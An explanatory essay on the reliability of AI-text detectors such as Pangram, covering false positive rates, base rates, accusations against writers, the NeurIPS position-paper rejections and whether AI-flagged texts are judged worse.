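Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested detectors on a kind of writing that institutions screen, using several years of applications to an American master's programme. They could assume that people who applied before ChatGPT existed had not used a chatbot. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay by 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram by 0.3%. These rates are higher than the rates for single essays because each applicant submitted at least five. Both detectors made many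 more mistakes when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use, so a school that punishes any trace of AI will accuse far more innocent people than one that acts only when the verdict is fully AI-written.

### What the maker reports

Pangram reports an even lower false positive rate for its own detector. The company says Pangram 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, or one in about 24,000, and catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. eesel AI notes that the false positive rate comes from a million English web samples, which works out to about 41 mistakes. Whitcomb, defending Pangram, cites the company's false positive rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words.

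These averages hide large differences between kinds of writing. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous version had false positive rates of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry. At the poetry rate, a magazine that received 2,000 poems by people would wrongly flag about ten. The paper also warns that lists, technical manuals, templated writing and dense equations are more likely to be flagged.

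Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes. Pangram's list for version 3.3 gives 0.49% for poems, about ten times higher, and 0.02% for recipes, about ten times lower. The rate for any one kind of writing must therefore depend heavily on the version and on which examples the company tested.

### What a flag means

A false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI. Readers and moderators want to know a different number, the chance that a person wrote a flagged text. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint, who runs an online community for romance readers, mistakes Pangram's false positive rate of one in 10,000 for the chance that a flagged text is human.

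The real answer depends on the base rate. Suppose a site scans 100,000 texts with a detector that catches 95% of the machine-written ones.

| Share machine-written | False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 19,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 19,000 | 8 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 1% | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 10 | 1% |

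If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the share of machine texts that the detector catches, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f* × (1 − *b*) / (*f* × (1 − *b*) + *r* × *b*)

With a false positive rate of 1%, a flag is strong evidence on LinkedIn, where Pangram classed 41% of longer posts as fully AI-generated. In the news pages of big national papers, where under 1% of articles contained detected AI text, a flag is about as likely to be wrong as right. veryfineprint's reading is about right if half the texts are machine-written. If nobody in a group uses AI, every flag is wrong.

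Pangram treats a false positive as ten times worse than a false negative, and the table applies that weighting. In the pool with 1% machine text, a site with no detector misses 1,000 machine texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts reduces the misses to 50, but it also flags 990 people, which counts as 9,900 on Pangram's scale, so the site would be much better off without it. In the pool with 20% machine text, the same detector cuts the total harm from 20,000 to 9,000.

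Texts that sound like a chatbot are more often AI-written, so a detector's flags are more often right when a reader scans only those texts than when they scan everything. That reasoning fails if the features that made the reader suspicious also cause the detector to flag human writing.

### Freddie deBoer's essay

In July 2026 someone accused deBoer of using AI in an essay he had published about a year earlier. The accuser pointed to a section of roughly 300 words about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, which Pangram classed as 100% AI-written with high confidence. deBoer scanned the section himself and got the same result, but he says that no language model writes or edits anything he publishes.

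He then paid for a Pangram licence and submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including the section on Coates. Pangram classed it as 100% human-written, again with high confidence. When he broke the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram classed those as human too. He also found that he could often get AI text past the detector by putting it among his own paragraphs, and get his own writing flagged by surrounding it with AI text.

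This probably happens because the detector classifies windows of text, so the same 300 words can get a different result when the surrounding sentences change. deBoer concludes that Pangram is "brittle", though he wouldn't call it broken.

The result for the whole essay deserves more trust, because a detector has more evidence in 5,000 words than in 300. But his accuser didn't need to scan the rest. Published error rates describe one scan of a document that a researcher picked without knowing the result, so they don't apply to an excerpt that somebody chose because it came back as AI. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 sections of 300 words, and a critic who tries them one at a time, then moves on to the next essay, gives the detector many more chances to be wrong.

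Whitcomb ran 80,000 words of his own writing through Pangram, including two unpublished novels he finished before ChatGPT came out, and it flagged nothing. He admits that this isn't an ideal test, because the detector may go wrong only on certain people's styles.

If he is right about that, errors are spread less evenly than an average suggests. A blogger who publishes 200 posts a year would have a 2% chance of at least one false flag in that year if errors fell at random at a rate of one in 10,000. If they cluster on particular styles, most bloggers will never get a false flag and a few will get several, which will look to everyone else like proof of AI use.

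### Writers working in a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against people who write English as a second language. It dates to 2023, when a Stanford-led team found that seven widely used detectors repeatedly mistook essays by non-native writers for AI writing but did better on essays by native speakers. Detectors at the time looked for predictable wording, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose common words.

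The leading detectors now seem to have this problem much less. Masrour, Spero and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 non-native essays from the 2023 study. They warn that a company can easily train its detector on a published test, and these essays have been public for years, so this is weak evidence. Pangram also reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on a larger set of non-native writing, or only about one essay in 3,000. That is about three times its general rate of 0.01%, though the company says it is not significantly higher.

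The best outside evidence comes from Isley and colleagues, who found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. The researchers could have missed a small difference because they saw so few false flags among early applicants, but they would probably have noticed one as large as that reported in 2023.

None of this clears older or free programs, which many people still use.

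### The dispute over African writing

In 2026 the argument moved from second-language writers to African writers, many of whom have written English since childhood. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes how the argument reached literary prizes. Pangram classed one winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as entirely AI-written. In October Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that "The Blue Fighter", which had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing, read like a chatbot's work and that Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Its Zimbabwean author, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, said the story was entirely his own. In November the prize confirmed him as the winner after a forensic review (Whitehead, 2026, *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Winner of AI Allegations After Forensic Review*).

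In The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, Timi Olagunju argues that judgments about AI writing are biased. Schools in former British colonies taught generations of pupils a formal, correct and carefully structured English, and Olagunju argues that American editors now hear that style as artificial. A Kenyan essayist who publishes as marcusolang concedes a resemblance to ChatGPT, including balanced sentences and a fondness for transitional phrases, but thinks ChatGPT writes like a well-schooled Kenyan rather than the other way around.

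The main evidence against the claim that Pangram mistakes formal African English for AI is a test by a blogger called Cremieux, which Whitcomb reports. If the claim were true, Pangram should have flagged The Pan African Review's articles long before chatbots were common. Cremieux scanned 150 of its articles from before 2024, and Pangram flagged none. The share flagged rose in 2024 and then sharply in 2025 and 2026. Training on the magazine would have explained the clean result, but Spero told Cremieux that Pangram had not done so. Critics also pointed out that Pangram classes Olagunju's own article as fully AI-generated, but that can't settle a dispute about whether to believe Pangram's results.

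Cremieux's test is good evidence against a large bias, since the detector flagged none of the 150 articles. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%, which would be disastrous for the writers wrongly flagged, and the magazine's essays may differ from literary fiction. But showing that the detector is biased would now require examples of older African writing that it gets wrong.

African writers could also suffer more even if detectors were unbiased. marcusolang's accuser was a person who thought the prose sounded like ChatGPT. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite. That is partly because people scanned winners of the Caine Prize, which goes only to African writing. But if readers are quicker to suspect African authors, they will scan them more often. A detector with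 the same error rate for everyone will then wrongly flag more of them, and scanning a group ten times as often produces ten times as many false flags.

### Why a writer can't prove innocence

A writer accused of plagiarism can check the supposed source and answer the charge line by line. An AI detector produces a score and some highlighted passages, but no source to compare them with. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say they never used AI and wonder what triggered the result.

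The best defence against a false accusation is a publication date from before ChatGPT existed, but this doesn't help with recent work. For that, Olagunju suggests that publishers look at document histories, drafts, research files and correspondence. These are worth asking for because most cheats won't have them. But some honest writers delete their drafts or use a program that keeps no history, and a patient cheat can fake a history by retyping a chatbot's text with pauses and corrections.

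A writer who can't prove how a book was written can lose a sale even when nobody has shown that AI was used. The Nigerian writer Jerry Falade's first novel had attracted an offer of more than $2 million when his agents withdrew it from sale. They said they could no longer authenticate how the book had developed "from origin to completion", a standard few novelists could meet. Falade denies using AI and blames racial bias.

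Denials don't help much, since guilty and innocent writers both make them. Whitcomb complains that some people publicly claim Pangram wrongly flagged their work but never supply the text. This makes honest complaints easier to dismiss.

Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, uses the Kundizeza case to ask what a detector's accuracy in tests can tell us about one particular text. How much weight a flag deserves depends on that accuracy and on how likely we thought machine writing was beforehand. Suppose that one prize-winning story in 1,000 is machine-written and the detector wrongly flags one human story in 10,000. About one in ten flagged winners would then be human-written. If one winner in 20 is machine-written, about one in 500 flagged winners would be. No one knows the true share, so two reasonable people can see the same score and disagree about whether a machine wrote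 the story.

### Scans, labels and rejections

A wrong result from a private scan usually does the writer little harm. In The Star's *I tested a popular AI slop detector. It felt empowering*, a New York Times columnist describes scanning LinkedIn posts and then messaging one writer, who admitted to having used AI for most of the post. If the scan had been wrong, the writer would have received an awkward message.

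Even rare errors add up across many private scans, though. Pangram had 120,000 monthly users by June 2026, according to The Decoder. If each of them scanned ten human-written texts a month, a detector that is wrong once in 10,000 would produce 120 false flags a month, and one that is wrong once in 24,000 would produce 50. Most would stay private. But the scans people post online are those labeled as AI, so false flags will be more common among public accusations than among scans in general. deBoer's trouble began when a reader published a scan that came back as AI.

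A label carries the site's authority, but the author can see it and dispute it, as on the EA Forum. A rejection may hurt the author's reputation less because the public never sees it, but if the site gives no reason, the author may not know there is anything to appeal. False flags hurt newcomers most, because people can compare an established writer's flagged text with their earlier work.

False accusations do the most harm when a publishing contract is at stake. Chakrabarty (2026) mentions in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* that Hachette cancelled the novel *Shy Girl* amid the year's accusations of AI use. A wrongly accused novelist could lose years of work and find other publishers unwilling to take the risk.

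Masrour, Spero and colleagues acknowledge that false accusations made with their detector can cause reputational damage and emotional trauma. Olagunju says publishers, schools and employers should never act against anyone on a score alone. That is clearly right for a book contract or a charge of cheating, where there are few cases and time to investigate. A forum that flags 19,000 posts can't investigate them all, but it can set a much stricter policy cap for rejecting posts than for labelling them, and have a person review the few whose writers object.

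## Whether a score can tell careful from careless use of AI

A detector can separate careful from careless users of AI only if people who think a subject through and check what the model wrote get lower scores than people who publish its output unchecked. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran into this problem in 2026 and published their tests.

### The rule for position papers

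The conference's Position Paper Track, then in its second year, takes papers that argue for a view. In its announcement of the 2026 track, NeurIPS (2026) asked for well-argued positions backed by evidence, such as "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society". In a later post about how they dealt with AI-written submissions, the track's chairs explain a rule that applied only to this track (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. Authors also had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

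The chairs' main reason for the rule was that generated text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, so an author who submits it leaves the checking to reviewers. They accept that someone might use AI responsibly, by personally verifying every line and using the model only to rephrase their own ideas. But readers of recognisably AI-written prose can't know whether that happened, and so many submissions seemed to break the rule that the chairs didn't think they could take authors' word for it. The rule therefore restricts wording, although the chairs were mainly worried about carelessness.

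### Checking the submissions

The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram. With its default settings it divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, and it flagged a window as AI-generated when it estimated the probability at more than 0.75. Of 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs had expected far fewer, because Pangram had classed only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. To find out whether the detector misjudges this kind of writing, they ran it on other collections (the chairs give the size of their own track as 969 in some places and 971 in others):

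| Papers | Number | Scoring 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

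FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, publishes papers much like position papers. None of its 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, reached 50% on Pangram. This is good evidence that Pangram wasn't mistaking academic argument for AI writing on a large scale, although with so few papers the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 2%, or about 18 of the NeurIPS submissions. The comparison doesn't show whether a score can tell careful from careless use of AI, because the 2022 papers were written without chatbots.

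Because a long window can hide a mixture of human and machine writing, the chairs repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. Part of this drop occurred because the detector does worse with less text. The chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers, and all ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows, only seven reached 90% and none reached 100%. With 50-word windows, the ten averaged 62%, so the chairs rejected that setting.

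Lost accuracy probably explains less than half of the drop. About 415 submissions scored 90% or more with the default windows. If a model had written all of them in full, the results for the ten test papers suggest that about 290 would have stayed above 90% with shorter windows, but only about 123 did. Most of the papers that fell below 90% were probably written partly by people and partly by models. If the chairs had kept the default setting, these papers would have been in far more danger of rejection, however carefully their authors had worked.

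### Twelve ways to use a model

The chairs then took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and tested 12 uses of AI on it, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model:

| The chairs' view | Uses |
|---|---|
| Clearly allowed | Proofreading; light copy-editing |
| Borderline | Heavy line editing; reorganising the argument's presentation; several rounds of editing by a model and a person in turn; translation |
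| Clearly forbidden | Writing the passage from a one-sentence plan; changing its claims or reasoning; writing a new passage; a person making minor edits to a generated passage |
| Diagnostic | Inserting leftover chatbot phrases; having the model complete between 5% and 95% of the passage |

Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permissible ones, even where the text had changed substantially. It never flagged a passage when the model had completed a fifth of it or less. The chairs acknowledge that ten samples is a small number. If Pangram flagged one in four heavily edited passages in general, it would still flag none of the ten about 6% of the time.

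The test's 12 uses differ in how much the model wrote and whether it changed the claims, but not in how carefully anyone checked the result. More samples of the same uses wouldn't fill that gap. The test has no case in which an author works out an argument in detailed notes, has a model write the passage, and then verifies every sentence. Pangram would probably flag that passage as readily as one that nobody had read. Ronacher (2026) writes in *Interpreting Pangram* that people who use a model as a writing assistant will have noticed Pangram classing their posts as 100% AI, even though they don't feel that way about them.

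### Rejections and requests for evidence

The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, and asked for evidence that another 123 complied with the rule.

| AI score | Further grounds | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
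| 50% or more | The authors had declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

More than half of the rejections depended on something besides the score. Submitting several solo papers to one track is better evidence of low effort than the score is, since the person probably didn't labour over each. A co-author's rejection elsewhere is much weaker evidence, and a careful author could lose the chance to appeal because of it. About 300 other papers scored 50% or more with the smaller windows but appear on neither list, presumably because they scored below 80% and their authors had admitted using AI.

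The 123 groups of authors had until 15 June to supply an online version of their paper with its editing history. They had to point to a version from before they used AI, showing that they had worked out the content themselves, and to another from just after the model's most substantial edits. They then had to show that the model had added nothing of substance and, from their own later edits, that they had checked the result.

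This is much closer to a test of effort than the score is, but it also has faults. The published rule had allowed AI in the research, so an author who developed an idea with a model's help and then wrote the paper by hand could have followed the rule and still had no version with content developed independently of AI. An author who checked every line and found nothing to change would have no later edits to show. NeurIPS had asked for declarations at submission, not version histories, so some honest authors may not have kept any. The chairs did offer to consider equivalent evidence.

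They asked for all this because the score couldn't show whether someone had used AI carefully. They write that authors who use AI extensively and believe they do so responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the rule. They don't think the research community should have to tell the two groups apart. Authors who limit AI in their final drafts save reviewers work, and those who use it heavily can keep records of what they did.

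It is reasonable to give authors this work, because only they know how they wrote the paper. But that doesn't make the score better evidence of carelessness. The chairs are saying that protecting reviewers justifies some careful authors losing out.

Some reviewers have taken a similar position by adopting the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*. They decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, though they don't claim that such prose is a perfect guide to how involved the authors were. They argue that reviewers volunteer scarce time and may spend it where there is less doubt, but that their choice shouldn't be read as a suggestion to accept or reject papers on evidence of AI text alone. NeurIPS rejected 77 papers based on their detector scores.

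The chairs published their post before the deadline, so it doesn't include the outcome of the appeals. That outcome would be unusually good evidence on whether high scorers are careless, since the chairs would have examined how 123 such papers were written. It would still be imperfect, because an author who withdrew might have been careless or might just have kept no drafts.

### The objections to NeurIPS's decision

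One rejected author complained on Reddit's machine-learning forum that NeurIPS had relied on an uncalibrated, proprietary detector that could produce false positives. Pangram's results on the FAccT papers and the ten generated ones partly address the complaint, because it separated human from generated academic argument well. But to calibrate it for this rule, the chairs would have needed to find out how often position papers with a given score had actually broken the rule, and they had no set of real submissions whose authors' working methods they knew.

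The same author ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports scores of 24% to 69%, and adds that the author doesn't take them as proof that a model wrote the papers. None of these scores alone would have led to rejection. But under the chairs' third rule, the paper that scored 69% would have been rejected without appeal if its authors had declared no AI use.

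If the chairs wrote those papers without AI, Pangram makes more mistakes on this kind of writing than their tests suggest. If they had a model's help, as many venues allow, then experienced researchers using AI can get the same scores as hundreds of the submissions. The author's test can't show which is true, but neither supports treating a score of 69% as a sign of carelessness.

ICML, another leading AI conference, enforced a rule that required it to establish only whether a reviewer had used a language model, not how carefully. Some of its 2026 reviewers had agreed not to use one. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers found that 506 of them had used one anyway, in 795 reviews. The organisers identified these reviews without general AI-text detectors, and a person verified every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had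 written such reviews.

Most conferences' rules are harder to enforce, because they allow some uses of AI and forbid others. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that a more accurate detector wouldn't solve this. A reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English follows most conferences' rules. One who uploads a confidential manuscript to a chatbot breaks them, even if they write every word of the review themselves, but a detector would rate the first reviewer's text as more likely to be AI-written.

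Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also point out that three reviews can read alike even if a model corrected one, expanded another from the reviewer's notes, and wrote the third from scratch. A detector that sees only the text would have to recover "a distinction the artifact does not encode". They want conferences to collect notes, editing histories and tool logs, and to decide in advance what share of rule-abiding people they are willing to accuse. They expect even a strong detector to flag more rule-abiding authors than rule-breakers, because they think violations are rare. Violations may not be rare in the NeurIPS track, where so many papers scored above 90%.

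### Substantial help and a score of zero

The NeurIPS case concerns high scores, but a discussion on LessWrong shows how little a low score can mean. When the forum announced its 2026 rules, Neel Nanda, the AI safety researcher who dictates drafts, listed four widely read posts that had received "substantial" help from a model. His editing of the model's drafts had ranged from light to heavy. A member of the site's team replied that all four posts scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector.

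Nanda's method probably explains the zeros. Most of the wording was Nanda's own, and the model worked from samples of Nanda's earlier writing, an approach that made detectors miss more text in Epoch AI's tests. Nanda also says the editing removes anything the model added that would be false testimony. So the detector cleared a careful author, as the moderators would want. But someone who rambled into a microphone for ten minutes, gave a model samples of their own writing, and posted the result without reading it might well score zero too.

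The forum's rules exempt research done with a model's help. Users in the discussion brought up a post on solar storms that was researched this way and that the moderators had picked out for special attention. One reader had shown it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. A moderator conceded that it probably contained more errors than they would have wanted, but thought the main thesis survived and that critics were wrong to blame the use of AI for research. Another commenter cared far more about knowing which facts came from a model than who had worded the text. A detector can't help that commenter, because an unchecked claim looks the same as a checked one once a person has written it out.

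A critic of the rules compared them to banning driving because some people drive drunk. Another user agreed in principle that banning only the drunk drivers would be better, but replied that there is no breathalyzer for how much human thought went into a piece of writing. The critic had suggested tracking how long authors spend on a draft and how often they edit it. Those measures would be closer to effort than wording is, though authors could inflate the time by leaving a draft open.

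Text that a model has entirely rewritten also often gets a low score. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but classed many AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The rate also depended heavily on which version of a model did the rewriting. Two scientists could each submit a chatbot's rewrite unread and get different verdicts because one studies medicine and the other sociology.

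Whether those results count as mistakes depends on the rule. NeurIPS's chairs considered heavy line editing borderline permissible if it kept the author's claims, and they were glad when Pangram didn't flag it.

### How much a high score should change a reader's mind

How much a high score reveals about care depends on how often careful and careless AI users each get one. Let *c* be the share of careful users whose texts score above the threshold, and *k* the share of careless users whose texts do. Then, among people who use AI,

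odds that a flagged author was careless = odds before the scan × (*k* / *c*)

Suppose 100 careful people and 100 careless people each have a model write a post. If the detector flags 99 posts from each group, the ratio of the careless group's flag rate to the careful group's, *k* / *c*, is 1, and a flag doesn't help distinguish the groups. If the careful authors rewrite so thoroughly that only 50 of their posts are flagged, about two thirds of the flagged posts are from careless authors and one third are from careful ones. The argument that recognisable AI text is unrevised text amounts to a claim that *k* / *c* is well above 1. The evidence so far doesn't establish the ratio, because researchers have tested detectors on texts whose wording they controlled, without observing how carefully authors checked their work.

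An author's understanding can be observed, but it takes more than scanning the text. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight questions about a research paper, such as why its authors had made a choice they never explained. Thirty-one researchers had 15 minutes to answer questions on one of their own papers and another 15 for an unfamiliar one. A score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. The study only compared authors with outsiders, though, not careful with careless users of AI. Payan and colleagues add that being able to check a paper doesn't prove that someone did.

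A high score can still be indirect evidence of carelessness if careless people are more likely to use a model. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 authors are careless and 240 of those have a model write their posts, while only 70 of the 700 careful authors do. A perfect detector would flag 310 people, and 77% of them would be careless, compared with 30% of the whole forum. A moderator would be right to be more suspicious of the flagged posts, even though the detector can't distinguish the 70 careful authors from the 240 careless ones.

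That advantage shrinks as careful people start using the tools. If 350 of the 700 careful authors used a model, the detector would flag 590 people, and only 41% of them would be careless. This shift may happen quickly. In the NeurIPS datasets track, the share of papers scoring 50% or more rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in a year, and careless authors probably don't account for all of the increase.

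## Whether detected text is worse

A detector that can't tell a careful author from a careless one could still help a moderator if the texts it flags are worse on average. How much it helps depends on how much worse they are. Several research teams have measured this difference by comparing AI scores with judgements of the same texts by conference reviewers, trainee novelists, ebook buyers or LinkedIn users, and the results vary greatly between these groups.

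### Papers at AI conferences

ICLR publishes the reviews of every paper, including those it rejects, so anyone can compare reviewers' ratings with a detector's results. Emi, who counted the AI-generated reviews at the 2026 conference, also ran Pangram on its roughly 19,000 papers. Papers with more machine-written text had lower average ratings. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an almost linear decline, with fully AI-generated papers rated about one point below fully human ones. Emi suggests that authors who rely heavily on AI may think their papers through less, and that model-generated research may not yet be a real contribution.

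Emi's analysis comes from the detector's maker and doesn't control for a paper's subject or its authors' experience. But Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), three researchers at Cornell, found a similar gap with a different detector. Their paper, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, covers the ICLR conferences of 2024 and 2025. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a paper as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Among reviews that showed little sign of AI, the average rating was 4.15 for AI-assisted papers and 5.12 for the rest, on a scale of 1 to 10. The AI-assisted papers scored 0.36 points lower on soundness and 0.31 lower on presentation, so reviewers were not objecting only to the prose.

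The two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. If ratings followed a bell curve with the spread that Sharma and colleagues report, a random rating of an AI-assisted paper would be higher than a random rating of a paper in the other group about 35% of the time.

Emi's figure may understate the gap. ICLR had removed some fully AI-generated papers before he collected the data, and his averages include AI-written reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, which made them look biased in favour of AI-assisted papers because so many of those were weak. The gap was only 0.59 points among these reviewers.

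None of this shows that using AI made the papers worse. Sharma and colleagues point out that inexperienced authors may be more likely to use AI and would have written weaker papers anyway. Their detector was trained on the output of two OpenAI models, so it probably missed some text from other models.

It is also unclear whether a moderate score is a sign of a worse paper. *MELD* (2026), which presents another detector, finds that papers whose abstracts have the highest scores get lower ratings. But when it divides the abstracts into ten equal groups by score, the acceptance rate is lower only in the highest-scoring group and roughly the same in the other nine. If that is right, a conference could learn something from a very high score but almost nothing from the difference between a low score and a moderate one.

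### Submissions to a management journal

The most detailed evidence on expert judgement comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, whose editors could see what happened to every submission. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, ran Pangram on the abstracts. These are the results for papers that arrived between ChatGPT's release and February 2026:

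| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Journals rarely accept a first draft, so an invitation to revise counts as a good outcome here. Papers with some AI text in the abstract did slightly better than those with little or none, but the difference could easily be chance. Above 30% AI text, a paper's chances fell sharply.

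Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly didn't recognise the AI text and judged the papers to be poor. That is plausible for 2023 but less so for early 2026, by which time many academics had learned to spot a chatbot's style. The abstract is also an imperfect guide to the paper. In a sample of about 230 full manuscripts, some had a lot of AI text in the body even though their abstracts scored low.

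The table shows that an origin filter rejecting every paper above 30% would have removed 1,190 of the journal's 4,715 submissions and 18% of the papers sent to reviewers. The journal would also have lost 55 of the 485 papers (11%) that earned an invitation to revise. The share of submissions earning an invitation would have risen only from 10.3% to 12.2%, because most of the papers people wrote themselves failed too. The loss would probably be somewhat larger in the end, since about a third of the papers above 70% that went to reviewers had no recorded decision.

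Part of the gap reflects who was using AI. Teams based entirely at institutions outside English-speaking countries were more likely to use it, and editors rejected their papers far more often whether or not they used it. After controlling for team location, readability and the handling editor, Gartenberg and colleagues estimated that a fully AI-written abstract raised the chance of rejection without review by about 19 percentage points. When they compared papers by the same author, the effect of AI on the decision was no longer statistically significant.

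That last result matters more to an author wondering whether AI will hurt a paper than to an editor sorting submissions from strangers. For that editor, a high score still points to weaker papers as long as weaker authors use AI more. An editor who already knows an author's work would learn much less from the score.

### Whether the prose is worse

The prose itself is harder to rank. Gartenberg and colleagues found that abstracts with higher AI scores did worse on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that penalises long words and long sentences. They contained more jargon and abstract nouns such as "operationalization". But they contained less hedging and fewer passives, and were more specific.

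*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts and rated the AI-generated ones as more readable than the human-written ones (73.0 versus 67.9 on average). However, participants with doctorates made more edits to the AI abstracts. The study's explanation is that experienced academic writers notice the quirks of AI prose, while less experienced ones take its fluency as a sign of quality.

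Fluent prose may also stop helping an author once reviewers no longer trust it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a review of work on AI in science, notes that AI-assisted papers written in complex language may be less likely to be accepted.

Good human editing can also raise a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing. Detectors that rely on the statistics of individual words were often more likely to classify the edited version as AI-generated. Detectors that compare how likely a text is under different models did better. With the first type, an author who paid for careful editing could get a higher score than one who submitted a rough draft. This may not apply to trained classifiers such as Pangram's, which work differently.

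### Trained writers and general readers

Readers' tastes differ more in fiction than in research. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three chatbots got the same instructions, including 20 samples of the author's work. For each of 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned a model, training it further on everything the author had published.

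Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better written without knowing which was which. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The study reports its results as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Machine text | Flagged by Pangram | Preferred by trained writers | Preferred by general readers |
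|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | 97% | 27% | 57% |
| From a fine-tuned model | 3% | 58% | 70% |

Pangram flagged none of the human passages. When the models wrote from instructions, a higher AI score strongly predicted that the trained writers would reject a passage, but not that general readers would. Clichés were part of the reason, since they were more common in the flagged text and the trained writers disliked them. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés, and the trained writers then slightly preferred the models' passages.

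In this experiment, Pangram flagged the machine-written passages that the trained writers disliked and cleared the machine-written passages they liked, so its results matched their taste better than they matched whether a machine had written the text. A literary magazine could have used it as a rough quality filter, but a publisher of popular fiction using it would have rejected text that its customers slightly preferred.

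The experiment has several limits. The writers were paid $75 a passage to imitate somebody else's voice, which is unlikely to produce their best work. A model that writes 450 good words may still write a dull 300-page book. The general readers barely agreed with one another, so their 57% is an average of very mixed tastes. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. But Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text, close to the figure for their own general readers.

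### What people buy

Sales are a cruder measure, but they show what people paid for. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) scanned the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. None disclosed whether it contained AI text. Books in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of early sales, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. On average, the books with the most detected AI text sold about half as many copies as those with none. Books with some detected AI text, but no more than a quarter, sold almost as well as their share of titles would predict.

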